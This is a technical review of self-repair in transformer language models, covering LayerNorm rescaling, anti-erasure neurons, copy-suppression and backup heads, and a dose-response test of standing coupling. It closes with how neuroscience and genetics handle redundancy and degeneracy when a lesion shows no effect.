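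On average, the models restored part of what many late heads had contributed, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. In Pythia-410M, one head's direct effects had no clear relation to the fall in the logit, which may mean that the rest of the network made up for nearly everything the head did.

### Rescaling what remains

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, comes between the last attention layer and the unembedding.

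LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. The output of a helpful head usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces this factor. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right token.

Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, 8 and 6, so its length is 10. Suppose also that the correct token's logit is the first number divided by the length, times ten, which is 8. One head contributed 2 to the first number. If the divisor stayed at 10, removing that head would lower the logit to 6. But the new stream (6, 6) has a length of about 8.5, so the logit is about 7.1. Rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

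For a head in the last layer of such a model, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

The first term is the repair. It can be large because it multiplies the right token's whole logit, and any one head contributes only a little of that logit. The second term makes the loss slightly worse.

Real ratios are much closer to 1 than in this example, but they still matter. A ratio of 1.02 widens a ten-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits, and a direct effect of 1 is already large for a head. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

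Rushing and Nanda estimated LayerNorm's share of the repair by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total. Averaged over many layers, it was around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. They regard this figure as a rough indication, because they had to clip each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1.0, LayerNorm restores 0.3, and the later heads and MLP layers together restore another 0.3, then LayerNorm accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

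The share due to rescaling also depends on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the response they audited, but they replaced values with those from an opposite input, which does not necessarily shorten the stream as deletion does.

### Neurons that stop subtracting

McGrath and colleagues had described erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to single neurons. If an early head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron stops subtracting. They call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head itself. If a third component drove both, the neuron would keep subtracting after the head was removed.

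They looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M after ablating a head just before it. On the tokens where this layer compensated most, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit in the intact model, so measuring the whole layer would not have revealed these neurons.

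A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also made small changes that partly cancelled each other out, so the few large responses don't explain all of the repair. The large responses also came from different neurons on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

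Erasure may not need to target a particular signal. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that gated MLP layers, a common type in recent language models, contract every direction in the stream. The largest term in this contraction amounts to 10–47% of a direction per layer, and it also damps what the previous layer just wrote. A layer that removes a fixed share of whatever it receives will remove less when it receives less. This could produce anti-erasure without any neuron having learned to oppose a particular head.

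### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can also oppose a prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

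To test whether this was the head's main function, they deleted everything else it did and ran the model on ordinary web text. The remaining function preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head is therefore useful well outside the naming task, where it had seemed only to favour the wrong answer.

The same steps produce self-repair when the name movers are missing. Without the name movers' prediction of "Mary", the negative heads attend less to that name and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the right and the wrong name.

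They also calculated how much of the repair this explained. For each later component, they took the change in its contribution to the logit difference after ablating the name movers, and divided it by the sum of all such changes. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. This is a share of the repair, not of the logit difference that the name movers had supplied, and it was measured on one task in one small model.

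A suppressor can itself have a backup. Removing head 10.7 leaves the copied token strongly predicted, so head 11.10 has more to suppress.

### Heads that take over the work

When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, but the backup name movers attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups attend to the name more. Because the backups raise the logits of names they attend to, this helps restore the answer.

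McDougall and colleagues based this account on the model's weights. For 141 names, they multiplied the matrices that determine what a name mover writes by those that determine where a later head attends. The products indicated that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads would attend more to that name and the backup heads less.

A backup head may already attend to the right token before other components are removed. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 placed 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model. Its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed.

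It is still unclear which part of the name movers' output signals to the backups that a name has been copied. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the part that raises the name's logit, by removing only that part from what the later heads used to direct their attention. Most backups contributed about as much as before, so the signal must lie in some other part of the output, which they could not identify.

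Rushing and Nanda add evidence that the name movers and their backup heads differ less than one would expect from their names. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally read, which is equivalent to zeroing every layer in between.

Because the responses vary so much, Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. They had assumed that self-repair was intentional, but the LayerNorm result changed their minds about at least part of it. Some of what looks like repair may result from putting a model into a state that never occurred in training. Ahmad and colleagues disagree and claim that one rule describes how later components respond.

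### Measuring the responses together

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these responses in the same experiments. They used the indirect-object task and removed the heads that retrieve the right name, which are similar to the name movers. Let D be the direct contribution they removed and H the resulting fall in the logit difference. Then

H = D − R − B − N.

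R is the reduction in what the copy-suppression heads subtract, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. The equation is true by definition, because N is defined as the remainder after the components' contributions are counted. The experiments determine the size of each term.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressors supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The suppressors subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they could supply little more repair. Once twenty or more heads were removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as the suppressors.

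The limit is easiest to see in Pythia-410M, where Gupta and colleagues removed the first ten retrieval heads one after another without restoring any. As the retrieval heads' remaining contribution fell, the other components contributed more and the suppressors subtracted less. By the tenth removal, suppression had almost stopped.

They also used path cuts to find out what the later heads were responding to. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. After this cut, the suppressors subtracted less. The backup heads, which had contributed more after full ablation, barely changed or contributed slightly less.

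In Pythia, the suppressors react directly to the retrieval heads' output, while the backups also seem to need changes elsewhere in the network. This complicates McDougall and colleagues' account, in which the name movers' output directs the backups' attention away from the name. Their evidence came from the weights of GPT-2 small, so the two models may work differently, or the direct connection may be too weak to produce the response alone.

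### Less repair in larger models

To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations so that each removed about 0.8 logits, then tested six Pythia models on the same 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the averages in logits. A positive value in the four middle columns indicates repair, and a negative value in the last column means that the model favoured the right name more after the ablation than before it.

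| Model | Removed (D) | Suppressors (R) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
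| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, while the three larger ones made up for less than half. Suppressors accounted for most of the compensation at 410M, and other heads did at 1B and 1.4B. One reason compensation declines with size is that larger models have less suppression to release. Suppressors subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model.

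Backups can still be important when the net response is small. In the 12B model, Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs, which made the fall in the logit difference 0.30 larger. Yet the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. Some heads may have reduced the fall while others increased it, but the researchers did not test this.

The mechanisms can also compensate for one another. At 1B, a single head was responsible for at least 90% of the positive response among the other heads. Blocking its response made the fall only 0.10 larger, but blocking the suppressors' response too made it 1.04 larger. A likely explanation is that the backup head normally restores the prediction, so the suppressors keep subtracting from it. When the head cannot respond, the prediction weakens and the suppressors subtract less. A mechanism's share of the repair can therefore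 differ from the harm caused by disabling it.

In the OPT family, the suppressors also released less as size increased from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. But both the smallest and the largest OPT model kept substantial repair as more heads were removed, so losing one mechanism did not eliminate compensation. Llama 3.1 8B also showed repair, although Gupta and colleagues tested only one size.

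They found a similar trend when they damaged the retrieval heads more mildly, by storing their weights as 4-bit integers. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between, and from 41% to 98% in OPT. All these results come from one templated task. They do not conflict with McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70%, which came from whole layers and factual prompts.

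### Why training might produce compensation

Compensation does not depend on dropout. The model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect was trained without it, as were the Pythia models in which McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression. Copy suppression was weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, but this is not good evidence that dropout strengthens it, because the Pythia models also use separate matrices for embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens, whereas GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both. A fair test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout.

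Rescaling follows from dividing by the stream's length whenever the removed output was aligned with the rest of the stream, so it needs no special explanation from training.

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why suppressing heads form. First, the heads may prevent overconfidence, much as Wang and colleagues had speculated, since a model gains little from raising an already high probability. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Second, early heads may learn to copy words because words often recur, and later heads may learn to correct the excess copying. Third, using the same matrix for input and output tends to make each token predict itself, which suppressing heads may counteract. This can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing heads also form in models with separate matrices. The researchers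 add that a head's use in the finished model may not be the reason it first formed.

Gupta and colleagues found some support for the idea that the network corrects an excess. They measured the logit difference after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, it rose above its final value before falling back, but in the two largest it peaked at the output. In four models that they followed through training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of this overshoot. They only observed the training, so they could not establish that one caused the other. The overshoot also disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

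Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis to explain the backup heads. On this view, the stream carries a provisional prediction, which each layer adjusts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may then be able to do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing when the stream reaches the next capable head, which then does the task. This could happen even if the network was never damaged during training.

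They tested one consequence of the hypothesis by adding a head's output back into the stream it reads. Some heads then contributed less, as the hypothesis predicts, and one in GPT-2 Medium contributed less the more of its own output they added. Other heads contributed more. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the researchers' informal observation that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They suggest that a model may need what these heads do on every prompt, and so dedicate particular heads to it.

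## Do backup components switch on, or were they opposing the primary all along?

When an experimenter removes the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads contribute more to the right answer. The primary component's failure may switch these heads on, or they may oppose its output all the time and stop when it is removed. Comparing the intact model with one ablated model cannot distinguish these explanations, because an abrupt switch and a gradual, linear change can both fit two data points.

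Ahmad and colleagues argue that backup components were opposing the primary component all along. They gradually changed the primary component's output and report that other components responded roughly in proportion. Their case is strong for components that suppress an answer, but weaker for the backup heads that look most like replacements.

### The dose axis

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) classified factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The measure was the verdict margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict, and these served as the primary components.

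Suppose a primary neuron has the value a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x) the contrast between them. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, and a dose of −1 is its value on the partner statement. At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. Doses between −1 and 1 are within the neuron's normal range for that pair.

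To measure another component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues first set the primary neurons to that dose. They then replaced the component's value with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run in which the primary neurons had received the opposite dose. The contribution, E, is the resulting fall in the verdict margin. E is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The primary neurons are at the same dose before and after the replacement, so the damage done by setting them cancels out.

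The law they propose is

E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component's "own" value is what it contributes when the primary neurons are neutral, and γ is the rate at which its contribution changes with their signal. A counterweight is a component with a negative γ, and a relay is one with a positive γ. For one late neuron in Mistral, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. This neuron lowers the margin by about 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the primary neurons are neutral, and it has almost no effect when their signal is fully reversed.

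If a backup component worked like a switch, its contribution would instead stay at its resting level until the primary signal fell to some threshold, and then rise. The table compares a hypothetical switch, whose threshold is 0, with a counterweight much like the one in Mistral.

| Dose | Standing coupling | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
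| −1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested only the doses 1 and −1 would get the same result from both.

### How straight the lines were

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose their candidates, which were neurons and parts of attention heads or MLP layers whose output promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 candidates that the primary neurons could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but the way they chose the candidates may explain much of that ratio.

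They fitted each line to the responses at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance at the new doses. This required separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, the law did worse in Mistral than predicting each component's average.

These results count against a sudden step in the average response, but they don't show that it follows a straight line. The new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit well, and a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the line as a first approximation. They couldn't test it further out because most responses flattened beyond a dose of −1.

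The design could also hide a threshold, because the fits describe averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average response would still rise gradually.

The opposite doses create a second problem, because a neuron with a sharp threshold can still produce a perfectly straight line. A neuron could be silent while the primary signal favours "true" and push towards "true" once the signal favours "false", in proportion to the signal's strength. At a dose of 1, the neuron is silent on a true statement but fully active on its false partner. Copying the partner's value therefore raises the margin by, say, 1, so E is −1. At a dose of 0 the neuron is silent on both statements and E is 0. At −1 it is active only on the true statement and E is 1. The neuron also fits both accounts, since it opposes the verdict on false statements in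 the intact model but becomes active on true ones only after an intervention.

Changing more than one neuron also complicates the law. The effects of two independent linear couplings should add exactly, but at low doses in Mistral, changing both primary neurons produced a larger response than the sum of the separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is changed, though a threshold could also produce it.

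Some support for a standing coupling comes from the trained weights, which ablation does not change. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the primary neurons write with the directions that each later component reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the match predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

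### Opposing the primary while helping the answer

Ahmad and colleagues feature one counterweight neuron from each model. All four lower the margin in the intact model and raise it when the primary signal is reversed strongly enough. They oppose the primary neurons in both cases, but the reversed signal makes the primary neurons push toward the wrong verdict, so opposing them raises the margin. At a dose of 0, where the signal is removed, all four fitted lines are still below zero. These neurons then subtract less from the margin, as in the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda described, but they don't add to it.

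A component with a negative slope can also help the right answer in the intact model. One part of an attention head in Mistral has a fitted contribution of 0.22 in the intact model, which rises to 0.30 when the primary neurons are neutral.

Another Mistral neuron has an "own" value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. These nearly cancel in the intact model, where the neuron contributes 0.002, but at a dose of 0 it contributes 0.095. A researcher who compared only those two states would probably call it a dormant backup that had switched on, although its response to dose is close to a straight line. A contribution near zero in the intact model is therefore poor evidence of a switch.

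### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The true-or-false task has no documented backup heads, so Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the primary components and made each partner sentence by swapping the two names. The intervention could affect ten of the heads they studied, all in the last two layers. Seven of these followed the law, and all of those were counterweights.

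Seven heads follow the law. Head 10.7, which suppresses copied names, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Two others are name mover 10.0 and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup although Wang and colleagues did not. The remaining four (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) are the only ones from Wang and colleagues' list of eight backups. Two of the other four on that list, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the primary heads, so they could not respond to them.

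Three heads did not fit. The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, fell and then rose. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding largely through 10.7. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing that 11.10 did not fit.

The other two exceptions, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. They matter more for choosing between the two accounts because both behave like name movers in the intact model. They are also among the eight backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied, whose combined contribution roughly triples once the name movers are removed. The evidence against the law is tentative, however. When Ahmad and colleagues took the partner's values from the altered model, as they had in the true-or-false task, all ten heads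 had reliable slopes.

Exchanging names might leave a true backup unchanged because the exchange keeps what the two prompts share. A dose holds the midpoint m fixed, so it changes only what distinguishes them. A name mover that receives its partner's value still copies a name, though the wrong one. If a backup head responds to a signal that some name mover has already copied a name, that signal could survive the exchange, whereas deleting the name mover would remove it. McDougall and colleagues did not find the signal in the part of the output that raises the name's logit, which is consistent with this explanation.

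Gupta and colleagues cut paths in Pythia, which released the suppressors but not the backups. A coupling that was present all along could still explain the backups, but it would have to run largely through other components.

### Different ablations, different doses

If any replacement value is a dose, researchers who ablate a component have been choosing doses without knowing it. Suppose a primary neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 4, which is also the midpoint of the two values. For the true statement, Δ is −4, so λ(v) = (v − 4)/2. For the false one, Δ is 4, so λ(v) = (4 − v)/2.

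| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from another true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Dataset average | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from another false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Under the law, a counterweight releases an amount proportional to the distance between the dose and 1. On the true statement, the same counterweight would seem to repair nothing under the first replacement. It would repair twice as much under the third as under the second, and three times as much under zero ablation if the proportionality held that far.

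Even replacing a value with the average can give an extreme dose when the contrast is small. If the neuron's values on another pair were 5.5 and 5, replacing the first with the average of 4 would give a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in either direction under mean ablation. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the typical dose was close to 0, but doses fell outside the natural range for 8% of pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6.

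The example also limits what uncontrolled doses can explain. The doses on the two statements add up to zero in every row, so a perfectly linear counterweight would release the same amount on average over a balanced set of true and false statements, whichever value the experimenter used. The choice of value matters for individual prompts, for unbalanced sets, and wherever the response isn't linear.

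### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

One objection to studying self-repair at all is that it happens only because experimenters give a network values it would never produce itself. The extreme doses and the rescaling that follows a deletion support part of this objection. The replacement values probably caused some of the repair in earlier studies and some of its variation from token to token.

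The responses persist within the natural range, though. At a dose of −1, one late neuron in Gemma restored 17% of the margin that the intervention had removed from true statements, and 25% for false ones. Replacing that neuron's value as well reduced the remaining margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08. The final normalisation cannot account for this, because dividing by a positive number never turns opposition into support. Ahmad and colleagues' limit of 4.5% on the share due to rescaling does not apply to deletions, but Gong and colleagues checked that case. With normalisation held at its intact values, the backup heads of GPT-2 small kept about 80% of the growth in importance that followed the removal of the name movers.

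Setting a neuron to a value within its natural range can still create an unnatural state, such as when the neuron has its "false" value but the rest of the network has processed a true statement. Other components do still compensate for the change. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, these components respond in the same way during normal use, so their response is not specifically a reaction to damage. An experimenter who removes the primary component will underestimate its contribution on either account. The accounts differ over whether the compensating components already oppose the primary in the intact model or become active only after it is removed.

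### What would separate the two accounts

Gong and colleagues interpret the backup heads' response as recruitment because it grows as they remove more name movers and because the model's answer gets worse when they block the response. But a coupling that was in place all along would also produce a graded response that supports the answer, so neither finding rules it out. The backups were already contributing 0.57 to the logit difference before any removal.

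Doses just below 1, which weaken the primary component only slightly, are the most informative. If there is a standing coupling, a backup's contribution should begin to change immediately, at the same rate as it does later, whereas if there is a switch, it should barely change until the primary has lost much of its output. Ahmad and colleagues did not test these doses, since their smallest change removed half of the signal.

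A better experiment would weaken the name movers in small steps and record each backup head's response on each sentence separately. It would also independently vary which name the name movers copy and how strongly they copy any name. If the responses of heads 10.1 and 10.6 stayed flat while the name changed, then rose sharply once copying fell below some level, these heads would be backups that switch on. A steady rise from the first small step would instead point to a standing coupling with the part of the signal that stays the same when names are exchanged. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model but which became active under ablation would be a counterexample to their account, and that their results do not rule one out.

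## How do neuroscience and genetics treat parts whose loss shows no effect?

Neuroscience and genetics have long faced the problem of backup components. Geneticists often disable a gene and find that the organism grows normally, and some patients still read well after a stroke has destroyed a region that healthy people use for reading. Researchers in both fields have learned not to conclude from such a result that the part does nothing. They face a further difficulty because brains and genomes can adjust over days or weeks, unlike a language model with fixed weights.

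### Redundancy and degeneracy

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) distinguish two ways for a function to survive the loss of a part. Redundancy is when identical elements perform the same function, and degeneracy is when structurally different elements do. The standard example of degeneracy is the genetic code, in which different triplets of letters specify the same amino acid.

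Degenerate parts also have different functions, so removing one may damage something else even if the behaviour under study doesn't change. If two parts are identical, removing one may have no effect on any test. Most of the backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to be degenerate, since they are also useful outside the naming task.

Edelman and Gally (2001) argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it. If they are right, biologists should expect that removing a part will often have no visible effect.

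Tononi and colleagues also proposed measures of both properties. The experimenter injects random noise into some of a system's elements and calculates how much information those elements then carry about the output. For a set of elements S and an output O, this mutual information is

MI(S; O) = H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let X stand for all *n* elements of the system. The redundancy measure, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) restate it in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, is

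R = (sum of MI(element; O) over all single elements) − MI(X; O).

Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the degeneracy measure as

D = sum over *k* from 1 to *n* of [average MI(*k* elements; O) − (*k*/*n*) × MI(X; O)].

Redundancy (R) is positive when the information carried by each element, added together, exceeds the information carried by the whole system. Degeneracy (D) is positive when small groups of elements influence the output more than their share of the system would suggest. In simulated neural networks, Tononi and colleagues found low degeneracy where each element affected the output independently, and where many elements had the same effect but no independent effects. They found high degeneracy where many different elements could affect the output in a similar way but also had independent effects.

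These measures rely on interventions, so redundancy can defeat them too. Take the overdetermination system, whose output is A1 OR A2, and compare it with a system in which each part has its own output. Suppose a coin toss sets each perturbed part to 0 or 1, while the other part keeps its normal value. The results in bits are:

| System | MI, A1 alone | MI, A2 alone | MI, both | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
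| Separate outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 OR A2, input off | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| A1 OR A2, input on | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.41 |

With the input off, either part alone controls the output, and both measures are positive. With the input on, the unperturbed part holds the output at 1, so perturbing one part has no effect and both measures are negative. (With only two parts, D is always half of R, so this example cannot tell the two properties apart.)

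Kocaoglu and Alexander also found negative values in some individual ten-node networks and consider their biological meaning unclear. Such masking is one possible cause. In another test, cutting a network's connections raised its measured degeneracy, apparently because isolated nodes never changed state. The calculation is impossible for even moderately sized networks, since 100 on-off nodes have 2^100 possible states. Albert and colleagues add that R is a single number and does not identify the redundant elements. The formulas are therefore more useful as definitions than as tests for a model with 144 attention heads.

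Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, define the same two words differently. They assume that a brain holds beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensations and updates them as evidence arrives. Degeneracy is the entropy of the updated beliefs, and redundancy is the divergence of the updated beliefs from the earlier ones. The two are related by

redundancy = cost − degeneracy,

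where the cost is higher when the updated beliefs favour causes that seemed improbable beforehand.

Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to lift a cup with the left or right hand, and still thinks so after learning that the person lifted it. Degeneracy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and redundancy is 0. If she then sees that it was the right hand, degeneracy falls to 0 and redundancy rises to 0.69, although either hand can still lift the cup.

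Degeneracy in this sense does not measure resistance to damage. Sajid and colleagues simulated people repeating words they had heard. They damaged one or both of two sets of connections and prevented further learning. Simulated subjects with no damage or with one set damaged averaged about 70% correct, but those with both sets damaged averaged about 26%. In one version of the model, damaging both sets raised degeneracy from 1.34 to 4.30, the highest value of any group, because the subjects were less certain what they had heard. The definition from Tononi and colleagues is the relevant one for backup components.

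### Several systems for one function

Neuroscientists once hoped to identify the brain regions that are necessary and sufficient for a given task, using lesions to find the necessary ones and brain scans of healthy people to find the sufficient ones. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy ended this hope. Degeneracy means that two different systems can each support the same task, so neither is necessary, and there may be no region the task requires.

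Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish several situations that would look the same after a single lesion. One brain may contain two systems that are both active during the task, or one active system and another that stays latent until the first fails. Or each person may have only one system for the task, but the system may differ between people. The first two cases correspond to overdetermination and to a dormant backup. In the third, some patients can still do the task after the lesion only because they never relied on the damaged region for it, so nothing has compensated for its loss.

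Bernard (2023), in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, uses the pyloric rhythm, which a small network of neurons produces in crustaceans, to illustrate differences between individuals. Two computer models of this network generated almost the same rhythm even though their ion channels and synapses had very different strengths. Bernard then imagines an experimenter who blocks one potassium current in many animals. The blocker might weaken the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, and the average would describe neither group well.

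Differences between people can also help identify alternative systems. If some people rely more on one system and others more on another, activity in the two should be inversely related across people. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, cite such a relationship between the left putamen and the left parietal cortex in healthy people reading aloud. This suggests two routes for reading, but activity alone cannot show that either would suffice if the other failed.

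### Why two lesions can do more harm than their sum

To test that, researchers need patients with damage to both systems. Suppose regions A and B are damaged independently, with probabilities *a* and *b*. If the task requires both regions, the probability of a deficit is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If either region is enough, it is *ab*. With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, 19% of people would have a deficit in the first case and 1% in the second. In the second case, as in the overdetermination system, damage to one region alone would have no effect, so any deficit after damage to both would exceed the sum of the separate effects.

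Friston and Price report three patients who fit the second pattern. One suspected reading route runs through the parietal cortex, and the other through the putamen and insula. Two patients had damage to only one route and could still read. The third had damage to the left putamen, insula and parietal cortex, and could not read normally. Together with the scans of healthy readers, this supports the idea of two routes. But only one patient had damage to both, and that patient had also lost more tissue overall. A larger study would need to compare patients with lesions of equal size that affected one route or both.

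If losing two parts together has a greater effect than the sum of losing each alone, that is weaker evidence for a backup system than it seems. A single system with spare capacity might tolerate the loss of a third of its cells but fail after losing two thirds. The simulation by Sajid and colleagues did not contain two interchangeable routes either. One lesion damaged the connections the model used to predict whether its answer would be judged correct, and the other damaged its ability to keep track of the target word. Sajid and colleagues left models with several alternative pathways for future work.

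A second lesion can undo the effect of the first. Damage to the parietal cortex may cause visuospatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, cite a case in which later damage to the frontal eye field on the other side of the brain completely reversed the neglect. The two regions were apparently competing, so a researcher who removed both together would have found no deficit and might have judged neither relevant. Some researchers therefore use Shapley analysis, which averages a region's contribution over many combinations of lesions.

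### What damaged brains can and cannot reveal

Strokes produce some of these combinations more often than others, because regions supplied by the same blood vessel tend to suffer damage together. Xu and colleagues used 581 real strokes to simulate a deficit that depended on a single point in the brain. The standard method, which tests each point separately, put the critical point in the wrong place, and the errors followed the branches of the blood vessels. More patients would not have corrected them. Xu and colleagues consider this a worse problem than unmodelled redundancy, which mainly makes a region harder to find. That is reasonable if the sample includes enough patients with damage to both redundant systems. If it includes none, adding patients with damage to only one will not reveal the redundancy.

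Brain scans of recovered patients can suggest which system has taken over. Noppeney and colleagues recommend alternating between lesion studies and scans. Researchers first scan healthy people to find the regions active during a task, then scan patients who have lost one of these regions but still perform well, to see which other regions are active. Finally, they look for patients who have lost those other regions too. Scanned patients must perform the task correctly, because otherwise unusual activity may reflect failure or extra effort.

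Activity far from a lesion is hard to interpret even when performance is normal. Friston and Price describe a patient with damage to the left putamen whose left precentral cortex was unusually inactive during reading but normally active during object naming. The precentral cortex still had the same function but had probably lost the input it normally received from the putamen during reading.

The timing of a scan also matters, because researchers who scan a patient only once, months after a stroke, cannot tell whether the system they find was there beforehand. *Multiple neural systems sustaining cognitive functions* distinguishes the immediate unmasking of a latent system from slow reorganisation, in which a new system develops after the damage. Price and Crinion's review, *The latest on functional imaging studies of aphasic stroke*, concludes that the recovery of speech depends on slow changes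 in the left hemisphere.

Redundancy also complicates a classic argument for separate mental modules. In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Neuropsychologists have often taken this pattern as evidence that different parts of the brain support the two abilities. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* reports that every conventional form of inference from lesions, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures.

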